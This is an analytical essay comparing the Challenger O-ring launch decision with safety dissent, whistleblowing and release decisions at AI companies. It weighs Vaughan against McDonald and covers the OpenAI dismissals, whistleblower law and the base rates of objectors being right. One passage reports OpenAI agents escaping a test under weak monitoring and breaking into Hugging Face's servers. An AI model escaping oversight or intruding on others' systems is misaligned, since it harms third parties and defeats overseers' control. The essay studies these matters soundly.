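In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was a mistake made by people following their organisation's rules. Hers is the main alternative to the account in which managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She called what went wrong "normalization of deviance". Engineers found unexpected damage and formally treated it as a risk. They studied it and found a reason to accept it, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe flight made that level of damage look normal, so a little more damage on a later flight seemed like a small step.

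The hearings contain good evidence for this, some of it from McDonald. On 2 May he explained why Thiokol had considered the eroded rings safe. The company had run tests with hot gas as well as the tests with cut rings that had reassured Mason. In the hot-gas tests, the first ring failed only twice, with 0.145 and 0.160 inches eroded. Thiokol treated this as a safety margin, although McDonald acknowledged that these test joints did not open either.

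McDonald had also given the August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters. On 10 February Feynman read out its statement that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical" alongside its statement that it was "safe to continue flying". McDonald does not seem to have thought them contradictory at the time.

Vaughan's account explains the night of 27 January less well. Lund and McDonald both testified that Marshall reversed its usual burden of proof that night, whereas Vaughan treats its demand for hard numbers as the normal standard of its engineering culture. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer on the call, still objects to the reversal. "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe," he told The Public's Radio in *40 years after Challenger*. According to the Daily Herald's *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster*, Russell's managers gave way under pressure from NASA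 and from senior people at Thiokol.

McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), written with the historian James Hansen, focuses on this pressure and accuses officials of concealment afterwards. Much of it is compatible with Vaughan's account, because people who have grown used to damage are easier to push, and managers can apply pressure without breaking a rule. Her argument is mainly about how the decision was made, so it would hold even if officials had misled the commission later. McDonald and Vaughan disagree over whether the managers knew they were doing wrong. The 1986 record supports McDonald on the pressure, though Mulloy denied it. But none of the testimony shows that a manager expected the joint to fail and launched anyway, so Vaughan has the better case on the decision itself.

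The charge of concealment is partly right. Mulloy left the most important fact out of his first account on 10 February, and the commission's staff discovered the launch constraint through their own interviews after the public hearings. But NASA's managers had mentioned the teleconference, and by 14 February Mulloy was describing Thiokol's objection in detail. There is little evidence that anyone planned these well-documented omissions.

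NASA's own history of the Marshall center, *Power to Explore*, instead argues that the commission oversimplified the events, mainly because it dismissed the testimony of Marshall's engineers and managers and distorted what the documents said about the hazards. The objection is sound on one point, because Marshall had not hidden the O-ring erosion from headquarters. The commission found that the people who approved the launch were unaware of the recent O-ring problems, yet Michael Weeks, a deputy to Jesse Moore at headquarters, had asked for the August 1985 briefing on them. McDonald testified that headquarters took the problem seriously, though he acknowledged that the connection with temperature might have been lost because his chart used the term "resiliency" and did not mention cold.

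That does not excuse Marshall's conduct on the night itself, when Mulloy and his boss spoke to the shuttle programme manager and did not mention Thiokol's objection. The history also simplifies what happened on 10 February. It says that "Morton-Thiokol officials" described the joint's history and their original recommendation, but in the transcript NASA's managers present most of the joint's history, and McDonald alone discloses the recommendation.

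At the end of that session, NASA official Philip Culbertson warned that the commission would find many memos in which one person had said no and eight had said yes, and that sometimes the one person would have been right. He did not say how many objections had come before safe flights, and without that count McDonald's case cannot show how often a lone objector is right. Rogers's complaint that Thiokol had punished McDonald for being right has the same weakness, since nobody can prove in advance that an objector is right. Rogers also objected that McDonald had been punished for telling investigators the truth, a reason that did not depend on the outcome.

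## The case applied to AI companies, 2023 to 2026

### Comparisons that leave McDonald out

Several writers have used Challenger as a warning to AI companies, but they discuss Thiokol's engineers as a group and do not mention McDonald's refusal.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the comparison to Challenger in 2023, in a review of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. He worried that the groups advising on a risky release could not block it, and he wanted to require approval from all four groups involved. He thought such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers could advise but had no veto.

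The 1986 record supports him only in part. Thiokol as a company had something close to a veto, but its managers gave it up during the caucus. McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch because his supervisor could sign instead. A veto would have stopped the launch only if someone like Roger Boisjoly had held it and his managers could not have overruled or replaced him.

In November 2025 the computer scientist Lee Pike wrote that AI had not yet had a disaster on Challenger's scale. He argued that governments should apply the existing certification rules for medical devices, aviation and infrastructure before it does.

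The 2026 essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* compares the eroded O-rings with Anthropic's use of its model Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its safety report and released the model. This resembles the years in which NASA kept flying with known O-ring damage more than the night of 27 January, when engineers recommended against a particular launch. The essay treats worries recorded in Anthropic's reports as equivalent to the engineers' objections, but a recorded worry is much weaker than a recommendation to stop.

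Barkett, Graham and colleagues make the fullest comparison in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which lists McDonald's memoir among its references. They build on Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept O-ring damage, and add the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that people urging caution at AI companies now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. Their support for this is thin, because they cite general works on AI competition, two of them from 2014 and 2016, whereas Robert Lund and McDonald testified about a particular meeting. They also admit that resignations and rewritten safety policies could equally come from companies that are learning rather than drifting. As a test, they propose that learning companies should revise their policies after new safety findings, and drifting companies after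 a competitor's move.

### Refusing, disclosing, resigning and warning

The word "dissent" covers acts with quite different effects. Refusing to certify withholds a person's name from a statement that something is safe or ready. Disclosing to an official body gives information to people who can investigate. Resigning withdraws a person's labour, and warning the public is an attempt to change opinion. McDonald refused to certify the launch and then disclosed the dispute to the Rogers Commission. He did not resign, and he spoke in public only when the commission called him.

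The best-known refusal to sign at an AI company was by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in April 2024 and declined to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, he risked shares worth about $1.7 million to $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal differed from McDonald's because he was protecting his freedom to speak later, and no release depended on his signature. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

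That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. It asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who disclose information about risks. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. The complaint was a disclosure to an official body, but it concerned contracts rather than a dangerous model.

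The named signatories have mostly done well. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two former OpenAI employees now work at Anthropic. But only Nanda signed by name while working for a company the letter criticised, so the signatories' careers are weak evidence of what happens to people who object by name and stay.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his shares vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a public warning, he wrote that AI companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He objected to the whole industry's direction, which no single release decision could have corrected. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly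 backed parts of his warning and kept their jobs. Anthropic employees could therefore say in public that AI might kill everyone, but this does not establish how the company would treat someone who tried to delay a release.

David Robinson's job at OpenAI was closer to McDonald's. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that AI companies were not careful enough and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's complaint carries weight because he had worked on so many launches, but he criticised the company's culture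 after those launches had gone ahead, whereas McDonald objected to a specific launch the night before it.

The closest parallel to the Thiokol engineers' warning is one given by two OpenAI employees. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, the two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, which cites The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitoring tools, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead, so the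 specific weakness the employees had named seems to have mattered.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang managed programmes for the safety team.

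OpenAI says an investigation found that the dismissed researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in, and it has not published the details.

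The dismissed researchers deny leaking. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that on 8 October they published a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. They feared that the dismissals would frighten colleagues and give the company a reason to restrict outside auditors.

Each also gave a separate explanation, which Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had worked with other companies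 on making sure AI models can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Such messages would make it hard for a company to establish what its staff had shared, which is a fair reason for concern, but they do not prove that anyone shared a secret.

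An outsider cannot tell from this evidence who is right without knowing what information the three researchers passed on, to whom, and which rule made that a reason for dismissal. The House Democrats asked OpenAI these questions on 29 October. In 1986 Thiokol's chairman answered a similar question, telling Congress that the company had moved McDonald because of how he had spoken about NASA. OpenAI denies any such connection. McDonald had also spoken to an official investigation, whereas METR and Redwood are private organisations, so the researchers were doing something different even if their account is entirely correct.

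### Who can stop a release

NASA wanted a signed recommendation before it launched Challenger. OpenAI's 2023 framework left release decisions to the company's leadership, which the board could overrule. A later version still relies on a recommendation from a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that version's provisions on openness inside the company, under which OpenAI documents what the group decides and why. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and anyone may report a suspected breach of the framework. These provisions let employees see the reasoning and object to it, but they do not make a release depend on an individual researcher's signature, so a researcher could not withhold one as McDonald did.

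Barkett and colleagues propose a rule that does not depend on a signature. A company would have to record each safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. This rule could well have stopped the Challenger launch, because Thiokol's objection never reached the officials who made the decision. But nobody on the call objected when Thiokol reversed its recommendation, so the rule would have worked only if the first recommendation still counted as an objection after Thiokol withdrew it.

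An objection could also reach people outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside AI companies report concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. It concedes that the steps outside the company will be hard to establish while companies admit evaluators only voluntarily. Under OpenAI's policy, employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. In practice many go to the press, and AIWI counted sixteen cases of anonymous disclosure through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

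### What protection the law gives

Company policies offer some protection. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, prohibits retaliation. AIWI's reviewers warn that the prohibition may not be legally binding, and that the policy does not clearly separate investigations from the company's lawyers and executives. Companies also have secrets worth protecting, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* accepts executives' fear that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

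Existing law protects whistleblowers most when their employer has broken a rule. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of lawbreaking. An employee who told the government about a dangerous but legal release might therefore have no remedy if the company fired them. The EU's AI Act similarly extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. American law also tends to protect government employees better than private ones, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, but private companies build most of the leading models.

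California went further in September 2025, when its governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. Before the signing, Bullock and Arnold described the bill as banning retaliation against people who disclose "critical risks" from those models.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still before Congress in June 2026. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. A worker who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court for double back pay.

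The bill covers reports to the government or inside the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups. A disclosure like McDonald's, made to a government commission about a particular danger, would fit it well. The bill would probably not cover Coxon's post, because he addressed the public and because Bullock and Arnold doubt that it covers highly speculative future harms. Conversations with METR or Redwood would not obviously qualify either. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring would have a good claim if the company punished them for the warning.

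McDonald probably returned because of political pressure, not a statute. In their letter, the House Democrats ask OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, but a letter from twenty members has much less force than the threat to Thiokol's NASA contracts did.

### Missing tests and staged releases

One objection to using Challenger as a model for AI is that an engineer can measure an O-ring. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI failures are more diffuse, and that people can't always tell a worrying result from normal behaviour. The difference is real but smaller than it looks, because Thiokol's engineers had damaged rings and bench tests, and NASA's managers could still call the evidence inconclusive.

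The Thiokol engineers' larger advantage was that they could name a condition for launching. They wanted the O-rings to be at least 53°F, and McDonald would have accepted 40°F. An AI researcher who says "do not run this test until the monitoring works" is in much the same position, because managers can check whether the condition has been met. Someone who thinks the company should not be building such models at all may be right, but they have no condition to offer for a particular release, so McDonald's refusal is a poor guide to what they should do.

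A company can also release a model to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, while nobody could call back a shuttle after its boosters had lit. This makes a mistaken release less harmful and so weakens the case for refusing. Robinson replies that OpenAI's trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these are growing as models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in partly supports him, because the agents escaped during a test, which a cautious public release would not have prevented. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models only after the damage was done.

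If a company moves to the next stage unless someone proves harm, objectors face the same burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers could not meet. Barkett and colleagues want companies to require positive evidence of safety at each step and to give the power to halt to people who are not responsible for shipping. The shuttle's history supports their view, since NASA had 24 earlier flights to learn from but treated their success as a reason to continue.

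### How often objectors are right

Few people would have heard of McDonald's refusal to sign if Challenger had flown safely. Anyone who judges objectors by the famous cases will therefore overestimate how often objectors are right. An example with invented figures illustrates how large the error can be.

Suppose that 1% of launches would fail, and that engineers object to 90% of those and to 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 launches, they would object to 90 of the 100 that would fail and to 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. About 85% of these 585 objections would be mistaken. Even so, a launch they object to would have about a 15% chance of failing, compared with 1% for launches overall.

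Delay could still be the right policy. If a delay removes the danger, postponing all 585 launches prevents 90 disasters and holds up the other 495 launches needlessly. This is worthwhile as long as one delay does less than about 15% of the harm of one failure. For Challenger the comparison was easy, because waiting for warmer weather would have done very little harm compared with the loss of seven lives and a shuttle.

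Deciding whether to delay is harder for an AI company. Marks says that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. If a rival releases a similar model anyway, a delay may remove only part of the danger. If it removes a third, the delay is worthwhile only when the loss from delaying is less than about 5% of the loss from a failure. That threshold also depends on how often engineers object to safe launches. If they opposed 30% of safe launches instead of 5%, only about 3% of their objections would be correct, and managers would have some reason to stop listening.

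Nobody knows these rates for AI companies. But under the same figures, if fear of retaliation silenced half of all objections, right and wrong alike, about 15% of the remaining objections would still be right. Engineers would object to only 45 of the 100 launches that would fail, and the number of those launches that go ahead without any objection would rise from 10 to 55.
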